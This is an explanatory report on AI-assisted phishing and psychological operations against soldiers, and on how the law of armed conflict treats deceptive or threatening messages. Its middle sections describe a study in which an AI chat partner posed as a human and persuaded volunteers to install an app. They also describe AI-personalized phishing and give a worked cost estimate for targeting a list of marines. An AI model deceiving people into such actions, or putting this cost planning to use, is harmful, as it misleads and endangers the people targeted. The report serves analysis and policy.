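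Researchers could hardly test such threats on volunteers, since a realistic test would have to frighten people with their own addresses. The June 2022 campaign might allow a comparison without a new experiment, because Ukrainian intelligence said that many of the messages contained outdated information. If Ukraine recorded who received what, researchers could check whether soldiers whose addresses were correct were more likely to leave their posts, or ask for leave to protect their families, than those who had moved. People who move tend to be younger, but researchers could compare soldiers of the same age and unit.

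## How does AI change the cost and scale of an operation?

AI can write a personalized first message for a few cents, while a skilled person would need several minutes. It saves less on long conversations, and it can't correct a wrong phone number, restore a blocked account or make a soldier trust a stranger. A sender who uses AI can therefore write to many more people for the same money, but won't necessarily achieve more with the same list of contacts.

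### Which work does AI take over?

AI saves a lot of time on researching a target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes software the researchers built to search the web for a person and write a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers more than 23 minutes per person. The targets were mostly students and academics, who tend to leave more traces online than a careful soldier.

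Writing a tailored email by hand took another ten minutes, whereas the software did the research and the writing for about four cents. AI also removes the need for operators who know the language. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around the romance-scam compounds of Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed since late 2024 said they used ChatGPT daily. It translated messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, adjusted their tone and drafted replies from the chat history. Hamas's operators, who used slang to hide their weak Hebrew in 2020, could now get similar help.

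AI could cut costs most by taking over sustained contact with targets. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. The AI kept to an invented life story, remembered earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. When each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app on the last day, 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human.

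That is about ten people compared with four, so the true difference could be much smaller. The volunteers had also agreed to chat, and the human partners had only six hours of training. But the test closely resembles what Hamas did to Israeli soldiers, and it suggests that a machine could do most of that work.

AI helps much less with reaching a soldier's phone or with getting the soldier to finally do what the operation wants. Even scam syndicates hand victims over to senior staff when it is time to take the victims' money.

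### How well does AI-written phishing work?

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They provide the best data on cost because researchers can count the clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on personalized phishing and covered 7,741 employees of a German university. AI models running on the researchers' own computers searched for each employee's email address, summarised what they found and wrote a message.

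| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (written by AI), 4.1% (written by people) |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The larger study's published rate for AI-personalized emails is 10.0 percent, but that calculation includes emails that never arrived. The rates in that column of the table are based only on delivered emails. Rates in the larger study are lower than in the smaller one partly because the university had trained its staff and warned them that fake emails were coming.

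The two studies had different results on whether AI matches a human expert. In the smaller study, the expert wrote a single email for the whole group of about 25 people, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. In the larger study, an expert spent seven minutes on each of 100 people and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The larger study is the fairer test of personalized writing, but its models were weaker than the best commercial ones, and a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles.

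Czybik and colleagues report that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but they could personalize emails only for the 51.8 percent of employees with public information online. Employees in that group who got generic emails clicked at rates between 3.3 and 7.6 percent, so personalization itself probably raised the click rate by less than that.

People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3 percent of the time, compared with more than 12 percent for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the telling details, though people with a large public presence may also be more cautious. A sender who knows a lot about a soldier might therefore do better to use one or two correct facts than twenty.

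The whole process cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or three cents each. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a lower cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email, but only for generating the text.

### A worked example with 2,379 names

Handala's list of US marines had 2,379 entries. Suppose a hostile service writes a personalized message to every entry, then chats for a week with anyone who replies. The expected number of people who do what it wants is

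acts = names × share with a working contact × share delivered × share who reply × share who act

Nobody has published these shares for soldiers, so the example relies on assumptions:

- Half of the contacts work. This is a guess, since reporters who called two dozen numbers could confirm only about four.
- 90 percent of messages to working contacts arrive, roughly the delivery rate in the university study.
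- 10 percent of recipients reply to AI and 24 percent to human experts. These are click rates from the same study, and replying to a stranger probably takes more persuasion than clicking.
- 2.35 percent of those who reply then act. Heiding and colleagues took this figure from marketing, where it is the median share of people who respond to a legitimate offer.
- Human operators earn $5.47 an hour, an estimate of the average Russian wage in 2023. They spend seven minutes on each first message and 15 minutes a day on each conversation.
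- AI writes each first message for three cents. In conversation it sends 20 replies a day, reading 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writing 50 for each one. The assumed price, taken from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, is $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. A week's conversation then costs $4.41.

| | AI | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 2,379 | 2,379 |
| Working contacts | 1,190 | 1,190 |
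| Messages delivered | 1,071 | 1,071 |
| Replies | 107 | 257 |
| Acts | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Cost of first messages | $70 | $1,520 |
| Cost of conversations | $470 | $2,460 |
| Cost per act | $220 | $660 |

AI writes the first messages for about a twentieth of what a human operator costs, but a week's conversation costs almost half as much as with a human operator, because the sender pays for the model to process part of the conversation again before every reply. Human operators may be cheaper than the table shows, since scam workers handle dozens of chats at once. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than AI, though cheaper models would change that comparison.

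For a list this short, the savings hardly matter to a state. Human experts would cost about $4,000 and get more than twice as many marines to act. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that building software like theirs takes 260 hours of engineering work, or about $16,000. A service would have to use the software on about five such lists to recover that cost. But if AI matched the human reply rate, it would get the same number of marines to act, six, for about $1,200 plus the cost of building the software.

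AI's advantage grows with the number of targets. The human operation would occupy 18 people for a week, which any intelligence service could manage. The same effort for a million names would occupy about 7,600 skilled people, whereas a sender using AI would mainly need more computers.

The result depends even more on what the sender asks for. Among Russians who contacted "I Want to Live", about nine in a thousand completed a surrender. At that rate, the AI operation would produce one surrender, but those Russians, unlike the marines, had made contact themselves. If the sender only wanted the marines to install an app, the rates from the WhatsApp test would give about 49 installations for AI and 46 for people. Both figures are probably far too high, because the volunteers in that test had agreed to the conversations.

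### What limits remain?

Cheaper writing doesn't change any of the shares in the formula. If only 17 percent of the contacts worked, as the reporters' confirmed calls would suggest, the AI operation would produce fewer than one act even if the model were free, so a better contact list would help more than a cheaper model.

The need for working accounts also limits an operation's scale. In NATO's 2018 exercise, most fake profiles copied from real service members disappeared within a day. AI can write a new identity's life story in seconds, but the sender still needs an account that the platform accepts and recipients don't report. Sending more messages also gives the platform more chances to notice a pattern. When the researchers tested the university's spam filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails, but they noted that reused sender names would have exposed the campaign.

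AI companies can also cut off a sender's access to their models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning two groups of accounts, probably from China, over covert influence campaigns. A sender can avoid this by running a model privately, as Czybik and colleagues did on a single graphics processor.

Finally, recipients have to trust the message. In the smaller phishing study, the sender's identity was the most common reason for suspicion. Fluent writing may hide a foreigner's mistakes, but a stranger still needs a believable reason for getting in touch.

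### What are China and the United States building?

The most detailed evidence of a state-linked system concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. The documents describe software that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles and creates AI personas, some tailored to a single person. GoLaxy denied the researchers' claims. When The New York Times asked the company for comment, a section about its government relationships disappeared from its website.

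Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The figure of 117 is uncertain. The Record says all 117 were Republicans, while The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) refers to all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, so someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a count of people. Axios could not verify the leaked documents, but the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced their public release the following month.

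The profiles of politicians show only what GoLaxy could do, but other parts of the documents relate more directly to soldiers. The Online Citizen, drawing on an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, reports that GoLaxy's clients included the Chinese army's 311 Base, which runs psychological operations against Taiwan. The company also held about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, roughly equal to the island's whole population, so they presumably cover most of its soldiers. Its American data reportedly included specific military units.

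GoLaxy therefore had a military customer and data that could help it target troops, but none of these sources reports that it sent them messages. Some of the documents are sales material and may be exaggerated. Even so, according to the documents, creating convincing fake accounts in large numbers was still a bottleneck. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company.

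Computing power can also be scarce. *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) found that Geedge Networks, another company that grew out of the Academy, complained of a shortage of AI chips in 2024 and turned to simpler methods. But Geedge was trying to predict the behaviour of whole populations, which takes far more computing than writing to a few thousand soldiers.

The United States wants similar tools. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"*, describes a wish list from US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's special forces. The command wanted teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) to "increase the scale of influence operations", and hoped to buy the technology on the list within five to seven years. It argued that its own personnel could not keep up with events online.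 A spokesman said that human oversight would be required and that the operations did not target Americans. The document expresses an ambition to influence foreign audiences in general and does not set out a plan to target enemy troops.

Staff shortages are part of AI's appeal. Major Austin Coombs, a psychological operations officer writing for the Modern War Institute, says that demand forces American teams to split into small groups covering large areas. He expects AI to help them analyse audiences, write content and test messages on simulated readers, but doubts that the simulations can replace a team's experience.

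In July 2025 the American research institute RAND found that the Pentagon was not well prepared to use generative AI for influence activities. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, based on interviews and a workshop, found little investment, no department-wide plan, and shortages of computing power and training. It calls generative AI "a tool, not the answer" and argues that AI mostly multiplies what influence specialists can already do.

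Most of this concerns influence work in general, but RAND names one tool built to use against soldiers. The US Army developed Ghost Machine to let operators use cheap technology for "mimicking, targeting, and influencing enemy soldiers". RAND gives no example of the tool being used in war and does not say whether it can hold a conversation or send messages to personal phones.

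## May a state deceive, frighten or tempt enemy soldiers through their phones?

In war, a state may lie to enemy soldiers, frighten them and pay them to desert. It may not promise them safety in order to kill them, threaten to kill those who surrender, or offer a reward for the death of one of their officers. These rules are much older than smartphones, but they apply to a WhatsApp message as they do to a leaflet, because they depend on what the sender threatens, promises or asks for.

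### The general rule

Lawyers usually presume that a state may send messages to enemy combatants (people who may lawfully fight and whom the enemy may lawfully attack) unless a specific rule forbids it. Gary Corn, a law professor and former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, writes in *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) that information operations are a "non-forcible method of war" for which the law leaves "substantial leeway".

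Military lawyers take a similar position. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (2019), by the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, says commanders may encourage enemy combatants to "defect, desert, or surrender", even though a soldier who does so breaks his own country's law. The Pentagon's longer *Law of War Manual* takes precedence if the two conflict.

Germany's 1992 military manual allows armies to spread false information to undermine the enemy's will to resist and influence its discipline. *Disinformation and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Eifuku, 2024) quotes this passage and describes how American propagandists in the Second World War falsely told German troops in Italy that Italian forces were printing their own surrender leaflets because Allied aircraft had not dropped enough.

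The presumption has limits. Tilman Rodenhäuser and Samit D'Cunha are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They acknowledge in the Lieber Institute's *IHL and Information Operations during Armed Conflict* (2023) that the law of armed conflict has no provision protecting "the truth", but they stress that a lie is lawful only if it breaks no other rule.

### Why a message is not normally an attack

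Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A text telling a soldier to retreat affects only what he thinks. For this reason, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to cyber operations by legal experts, excludes psychological operations from the definition. Under its Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if the sender can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects.

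The Tallinn experts were willing to count severe mental suffering if it was comparable to injury. Eifuku, a researcher at Japan's defence ministry institute, finds it hard to imagine disinformation causing that much harm. He draws a comparison with Japanese criminal law, under which temporary distress is not an injury but lasting, medically recognised symptoms can be. He found no case of disinformation producing such symptoms. He was writing about civilians, and soldiers under fire may be closer to breakdown, but it would be very hard to separate the effect of a text message from that of the shelling.

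The definition of an attack matters because many rules apply only to attacks, such as the ban on causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It matters more for mass texts like the one in Avdiivka, which also reached medics and a journalist, than for a message that reaches only a soldier. The law already allows the enemy to shoot that soldier, so calling the message an attack would not in itself make it illegal.

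### Which states do the rules bind?

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined, so the treaty does not govern the war between them. India and Pakistan are not parties either. Where the treaty does not apply, older treaties and customary law (practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding) supply most of the missing rules.

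| Rule | Main source | Does it bind states outside Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
| No killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy | Additional Protocol I, Article 37 | Yes for killing and injuring; the United States rejects the part on capture |
| No treacherous killing or wounding | Hague Regulations of 1907, Article 23(b) | Yes |
| No ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors | Additional Protocol I, Article 40 | Yes, as custom |
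| No killing or ill-treating captured or wounded soldiers | Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Yes; every state is a party to the Conventions |
| No forcing enemy nationals to take part in operations against their own country | Hague Regulations, Article 23 | Yes |

Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha add that threatening to kill, rape, torture or ill-treat captured or wounded soldiers is illegal, so a state may not send such a threat by phone message.

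A state can't avoid these rules by using a front group. It must ensure that its own forces, and any group acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, obey the law. If Iran's intelligence ministry directed the threats to Americans in Bahrain, Iran is legally responsible for their content. The remaining doubt about Handala's chain of command therefore matters legally as well as politically.

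### Six messages

The table applies the rules to six invented messages, all sent to a soldier's phone by a state at war with the soldier's country.

| Message | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| "Stay in this trench and you will die." | Yes |
| A forged order from the commander to withdraw | Yes, in the usual view |
| "Walk to the bridge unarmed and you will be safe", followed by shelling of the bridge | No |
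| "We are taking no prisoners." | No |
| "Cross the line and we will pay you $10,000." | Yes |
| "We will pay $10,000 for your captain's death." | No |

#### A threat of death in battle

The law doesn't forbid spreading fear among enemy troops. In general, a sender may threaten anything an army may lawfully do, and an army may lawfully attack soldiers who have not surrendered. The text about finding soldiers' bodies when the snow melts was therefore lawful toward the soldiers who received it. The threat to fire missiles at American sailors in Bahrain was probably lawful too, if the recipients were still serving.

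The threat can also be a bluff. One example of a lawful ruse in the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps handbook is falsely claiming military superiority to make enemy forces surrender. A sender may therefore tell soldiers that they are surrounded when they are not. This reasoning does not cover a threat to bomb a soldier's family home, because an army may not attack his children. Other rules protect the family.

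#### A forged order to withdraw

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses of war, which mislead the enemy without breaking any other rule and without abusing his trust in a legal protection. It lists misinformation as an example. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*, the lawyer Lisa Cohen considers a deepfake of a military commander ordering his forces to retreat from strategically important cities, and concludes that it would most likely be a lawful ruse. Rule 123 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* allows "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander".

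Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crocket write in the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that a deepfaked order to move troops or supplies is a lawful ruse. American commanders may even use a ruse to make enemy units fire on each other.

The same handbook allows forces to use the enemy's codes and passwords, because armies are expected to guard against this. That reasoning probably extends to an order sent from a comrade's hijacked Signal account. It is doubtful that a deepfake video of a commander in uniform would break the separate ban on misusing enemy uniforms and insignia, because the handbook limits that ban to "concrete visual objects" and allows some uses of enemy uniforms outside combat.

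Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, argues instead that a deepfaked order could be perfidy if it leads troops into a position where the enemy kills or captures them. This is hard to reconcile with Article 37, which he quotes. Perfidy requires the victim to rely on a protection under the law of armed conflict, such as the protection of people who surrender. A soldier who obeys a forged order is relying on his commander, not on such a protection.

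Akkuş gives the example of a state that falsely broadcasts that few men remain in a village, then uses hidden soldiers to ambush the 500 enemy troops sent to capture it. He first suggests that this is perfidy on a literal reading, but later concludes that the state could probably defend it as a ruse, because the victims had not relied on any legal protection. The same reasoning appears to apply to a forged order.

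A false announcement of peace is more likely to be illegal. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, an older American military text, the US Army considered it treacherous to broadcast a false report of an armistice. The current handbook still forbids pretending that hostilities have stopped in order to gain a military advantage. A deepfake like the one of Vladimir Putin announcing peace in 2022 could therefore be illegal if the enemy used it to attack soldiers who had let down their guard. The deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender is closer to a forged order. If soldiers had obeyed and Russia had treated them properly as prisoners, it is hard to see what legal protection the sender would have betrayed.

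Lying to soldiers can endanger civilians, even when the lie itself is lawful. In a scenario by Jensen and Crocket, an army fakes a video announcing its own surrender, then attacks when civilians come out of hiding to celebrate. The army has committed perfidy, and it may also have broken its duty under Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians.

Responsibility is less clear when the deceived side does the killing, for example when a forged order leads an artillery battery to shell a school. Corn, in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, considers a similar problem with AI that deceives enemy sensors. He thinks it would be hard to show that someone who misleads an enemy controls that enemy's weapons, and warns that holding the deceiver responsible might relieve the deceived side of its own duty to take precautions. But he notes that the *Oslo Manual*, another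 expert guide, leaves open the possibility that the deceiver is responsible if the harm to civilians was foreseeable.

#### A false promise of safe surrender

A sender who tells soldiers to walk to a bridge unarmed and then shells them there has committed perfidy. The act meets every element of perfidy in the American view, because the message invites the soldiers to trust in a legal protection, the sender intends to betray that trust, and the betrayal leads directly to death or injury. The law also forbids attacking people who are clearly surrendering, so the shelling would be illegal even without the message.

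Lawyers more often discuss the reverse case, in which an army pretends to surrender and then attacks. The definition covers both, since it applies whether the victim believes he is entitled to protection or must give it. It would also cover another of Cohen's examples, a deepfaked Red Cross official who invites commanders to peace talks so that the enemy can attack them on the way.

If a trick leads to a soldier's capture rather than death, its legality can depend on which state uses it. Additional Protocol I prohibits capturing an enemy by perfidy. Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* counts capture as a relevant harm only for parties to that treaty. The United States, which is not a party, would not call such a capture perfidy, although it separately bans misusing a flag of truce and feigning non-hostile relations.

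The fake dating profiles that Ukraine attributes to Russian agents may also break the ban on perfidy. American lawyers count posing as a civilian to kill or wound enemy forces as perfidy. A soldier who goes to meet a woman from a dating site relies on her affection, but he also lets her approach because he takes her for a civilian, whom the law forbids him to attack. The methadone cases have a further problem, because the law bans poison as a weapon whatever identity the sender assumes. The law of armed conflict does not forbid posing as a civilian only to spy, though a captured spy may face prosecution.

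#### A threat to take no prisoners

Under Article 40 of Additional Protocol I, armies must "give quarter", meaning they must spare enemies who surrender. They may not order that there be no survivors, threaten an enemy with this, or fight on that basis. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Why "Take No Survivors" Orders Are Prohibited Under International Humanitarian Law* explains that the threat alone breaks the rule. Threatening to leave no survivors is therefore illegal even as a bluff, unlike a false threat of artillery fire.

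This ban also binds states outside the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the ICRC's study of customary law, found that state practice had established the ban in both international and civil wars.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes "declaring that no quarter will be given" a war crime, as the University of Nottingham's *Denial of quarter* records. A legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network takes this to include threats, typically ones meant to terrorise the enemy or make him surrender immediately. But the court's official definition requires the person making the declaration to have effective command or control over the forces it is addressed to. A propagandist who commands nobody might therefore escape conviction for this crime, even though his state has broken the law.

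The wording of a threat can decide whether it is legal. "You will die if you stay" leaves soldiers the option of surrender, but "nobody will leave this trench alive, whether they surrender or not" is a threat to kill them even if they surrender. The message in Bahrain telling Americans to say their final goodbyes was frightening, but the published wording contains no threat that Iran would kill anyone who surrendered.

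#### Payments for desertion and for killing

American forces may offer enemy soldiers rewards, including ones "intended to corrupt" them. A state may therefore pay a soldier to desert, change sides or provide information that it then uses to attack his unit.

But a state may not pay an enemy soldier to kill one of his officers. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps forbid rewards for killing or wounding enemy personnel, whether the target is a named person or a whole class, such as officers. They also forbid offers for an enemy "dead or alive". This is partly because someone who stands to be paid for a death has less reason to accept a surrender, and partly because bounties draw undisciplined private killers into the war. The U.S. Army's 1956 manual based the ban on the Hague rule against treacherous killing. A reward for capturing an officer unharmed is allowed.

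A state may therefore pay a soldier to text it his captain's location, then kill the captain with a drone, but it may not pay the soldier to shoot the captain. The distinction is strange, but it leaves the killing to regular forces, which must themselves obey the law of armed conflict.

### Does generative AI change the answer?

The six answers are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the message. Corn therefore argues that using generative AI in information operations is not unlawful in itself. But he warns that AI makes realistic fakes and psychological targeting much cheaper, which could make it easier to terrorise civilians or incite illegal violence. He thinks the technology is changing too quickly for a definitive legal analysis.

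Lawyers at the ICRC emphasize the limits more, but they don't dispute the basic permission. Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser there, wrote in February 2026 that armies may use AI to mislead an enemy as long as they obey the law of armed conflict. He disagrees with Corn mainly about what armies should do beyond obeying the existing rules.

Devidal is concerned about "cognitive warfare", a loosely defined term for efforts to influence how people think as well as what they believe. He wants armies to assess the wider effects of such operations and prevent harm. He fears, for example, that soldiers who lose trust in their commanders will become undisciplined, and armies depend on discipline to make soldiers obey the law. A soldier who no longer believes any order might ignore a genuine order to spare prisoners.

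This is a serious argument, but it applies equally to older propaganda. Germany's 1992 manual explicitly allowed armies to use lies to influence enemy discipline. If the risk to discipline were enough to make a message illegal, states would have to give up a method they have long considered lawful, with or without AI. Devidal could reply that AI makes the harm much larger, but he acknowledges that it is hard to identify real examples of cognitive warfare with certainty. Much of his concern is about brain-computer interfaces, drugs and sensory devices, which are very different from text messages. He also invokes human rights such as freedom of thought, but lawyers disagree about how far a state owes these rights to enemy soldiers beyond its control.

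Others think the law needs to change. Cohen considers it poorly suited to deepfakes, mainly because it is unclear when a fake that causes panic among civilians becomes an attack or a threat of violence. Just Security's *Protecting the information space in times of armed conflict* questions the traditional assumption that disinformation is generally permissible unless it is perfidious. Jensen and Crocket suggest options ranging from a ban on publicly available deepfakes in war to watermarks on genuine footage. States seem unlikely to agree to ban a form of deception they expect to find useful, and Akkuş admits that his own proposals have doubtful prospects. An army could, however, watermark its own orders without any such agreement, so that its soldiers can recognise fakes.

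AI that holds conversations creates a practical problem under the existing rules. A commander can read a leaflet before approving it, but nobody can check every reply from a language model that is chatting with a thousand soldiers. The model might improvise a threat to kill prisoners or a false promise of a truce. Corn asks when a state becomes responsible for an AI agent that deceives people in ways that may break the law. The question has no settled answer, but a state that chose to deploy the system would struggle to argue that the messages were not its own.

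Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Such reviews might catch some of these problems earlier. Akkuş thinks deepfakes are covered, and the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot built to persuade enemy troops. A reviewer could test whether the chatbot ever makes an illegal threat or offer. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but US policy requires legal reviews of weapons, including cyber weapons.

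### Does it matter that a message is tailored to one person?

No rule forbids exploiting a combatant's personal weaknesses. A state may offer money to a soldier because it knows he gambles, or write to a lonely soldier about going home. Using this knowledge may make the message more effective, but it doesn't make lawful persuasion an offence.

A message might count as an attack if the sender's personal knowledge of the target makes physical injury foreseeable. In a master's dissertation, *Digital Psychological Operations and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Brown (2023) imagines an intelligence officer who urges an enemy commander to surrender and attaches a flashing image, knowing that the commander has epilepsy. Brown compares this with laying a mine. The negotiators of Additional Protocol I generally felt that a mine could count as an attack if it directly endangered someone, even before anyone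 stepped on it. In a similar American case, a grand jury indicted a man for assault with a deadly weapon after he sent a flashing image to a journalist with epilepsy in 2016.

Brown finds it easier to call the image an attack when the sender aims it at one person's known epilepsy than when the sender shows it to millions of Facebook users, a few of whom happen to have the condition. Tailoring therefore has some legal significance, but the commander is still a lawful target, so sending him the image could be a lawful attack.

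Judges have disagreed about how broadly to define "attack". In a 2021 International Criminal Court appeal concerning Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, two of the five judges took it to mean combat action. Judge Ibáñez Carranza, dissenting, argued that the definition should depend on an act's intended or foreseeable consequences, and she included preparation for combat. Under her reading, a text that tricks a soldier into revealing his position for an artillery strike might be part of the attack. This is a minority opinion, but Brown thinks it may influence how states interpret the term.

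Brown also applies this broader approach to doxxing. If a state publishes soldiers' names and addresses so that others will kill them, the publication could be part of the attack. Handala named people it said worked for Israel's military and told its readers to "respond" to them. This raises the question of whether the publication was part of an attack, although "respond" could mean many things. If a publisher also offered money for killing the people it named, the ban on bounties would apply whether or not the publication was an attack.

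In some ways, tailoring can make an operation easier to justify legally. A mass text about death or defeat reaches everyone in range, including civilians, while a message to one verified soldier can avoid them. This works only if the sender's data is accurate. Some of the people threatened in the Gulf may already have left the armed forces, in which case the senders were threatening civilians.

Tailoring could also affect whether blackmail is lawful. Suppose a sender finds compromising photographs of a radar operator and threatens to publish them unless he switches off the radar during an air raid. The Hague Regulations forbid a state to compel enemy nationals to take part in operations against their own country. American lawyers exclude bribery and propaganda from this ban because neither amounts to compulsion. Blackmail is harder to exclude, since the operator may feel that he has no real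 choice. The more damaging the photographs are, the stronger the case that the sender has compelled him. If the sender demanded only that he desert, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because deserting isn't taking part in operations against his country.

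## What does the law say when messages reach families, prisoners or troops in peacetime?

A state at war may frighten enemy soldiers, but it may not terrorise civilians or display its prisoners publicly. Both rules matter for phone campaigns, which rarely reach only combatants. The texts in the Donbas reached civilians as well as troops, and later senders threatened soldiers' families. The ban on terrorising civilians is hard to apply to personalized threats, because it protects populations and such threats usually concern one family. Neither rule applies in peacetime, and the law that does apply is much less settled.

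### Threats to families

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I bans acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. The ban is also customary law, so it binds the United States, Israel and Iran. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that it applies in civil wars too. A soldier's parents, spouse and children are civilians unless they also serve.

Much of the case law comes from the trials of commanders who besieged Sarajevo in the 1990s. As Brown explains, the judges defined terror as "extreme fear" and required proof that the accused intended to cause it. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, they gave the example of a credible, well-publicised threat to bombard a civilian settlement indiscriminately. On appeal in that case, the judges held that civilians need not actually have been terrified, but the judges in a later appeal required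 "grave consequences", which could include extreme fear without death or injury.

To break the rule, the sender must also aim at a population. The first *Tallinn Manual* says that terrifying "one or only a few individuals" is not enough. But violence against one person breaks the rule if its purpose is to terrorise many others.

A false death notice like the one Liam Collins described is cruel, but it probably falls outside Article 51(2) because it reports a death and doesn't threaten further violence. If the senders mainly wanted the parents to call their sons so that the calls would reveal the unit's position, as in his account, terror was not their primary purpose either. The notice might still breach the duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, but it is uncertain whether sending a text message counts as a military operation.

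A threat to strike a soldier's home, like the ones Ukraine reported in June 2022, comes closer to breaching the ban. An accused state could reply that it was trying to make the soldiers desert, not to terrorise civilians, and that it sent the threats to combatants, whose families might never see them.

The first part of that defence is weak because terror is usually a means to something else. According to Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha's *Foghorns of war*, Galić wanted to "rid" Sarajevo of its population, and the tribunal still convicted him. The judges did exclude fear that is only a side effect of military action, but the action must otherwise be lawful. Bombing a soldier's children because he stays at the front is unlawful.

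The second part is stronger, since a message to one soldier about one house may frighten nobody else. A single such threat probably does not meet the test, even though carrying it out would be a war crime. The case against the sender improves if thousands of families receive threats, or if the sender publicises a few so that whole towns are afraid.

Families under occupation have better protection. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans "all measures of intimidation or of terrorism" against civilians in enemy hands, including those in occupied territory. A prosecutor would not have to show that the sender targeted a population, so Russia would break this rule by threatening a Ukrainian soldier's parents in occupied Melitopol, even if it threatened nobody else. Article 33 does not protect parents in Lviv, because Russia does not control their city.

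Publishing a list of relatives is not in itself a threat of violence, but senders can make it one by adding a warning, as Handala did with its list of about 190 people linked to Israel's military or government. Some of them were presumably civilian officials. It is unclear whether 190 people count as a population, but a public list can also frighten anyone who expects to be on the next one.

Such lists may fit better under the rule that a state must not encourage others to break the law of armed conflict when violations are likely or foreseeable. Brown compares two messages sent into a besieged town. One claims that collaborators are everywhere and "must be taken care of", which is probably too vague to break the rule. The other names several civilians, gives their locations and labels them traitors. The case that its sender has broken the rule is much stronger, because somebody may well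 attack those civilians. The same reasoning would apply to a list of soldiers' wives with their addresses and a call for revenge.

### Prisoners as messengers

A captured soldier can be very persuasive, because his comrades know his face and voice. But Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires his captors to protect him from "insults and public curiosity". Mahnad (2022), a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* that this protection covers photographs, recordings of interrogations and private conversations, letters and other personal data. Mahnad says a prisoner's consent makes no difference, because prisoners depend entirely on their captors and the Convention does not let them give up their rights.

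The rule protects a prisoner's safety as well as his dignity. A Russian who tells his old unit on video that he surrendered willingly may face prosecution after a prisoner exchange, and his family may suffer too.

Russia and Ukraine have both publicised prisoners. Early in the full-scale invasion, accounts associated with the Ukrainian government showed captured Russians at live-streamed press conferences and during interrogations. Russia's state news agency named a captured Ukrainian, Vladimir Yankov, and credited a text message with his surrender. On Mahnad's reading, both practices are unlawful even if the prisoners agreed and their captors treated them well. Ukraine promises secrecy to men who surrender through "I Want to Live", which is much closer to what the Convention requires.

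Lawyers disagree about when captors may identify a prisoner. The British government and the ICRC would allow it if there is a compelling public interest, for example because he is wanted for war crimes. The ICRC would also allow it if the prisoner's vital interests require it, for example when he is missing. Persuading his friends to surrender fits neither exception. Brown doubts that either exception has a firm basis in existing law.

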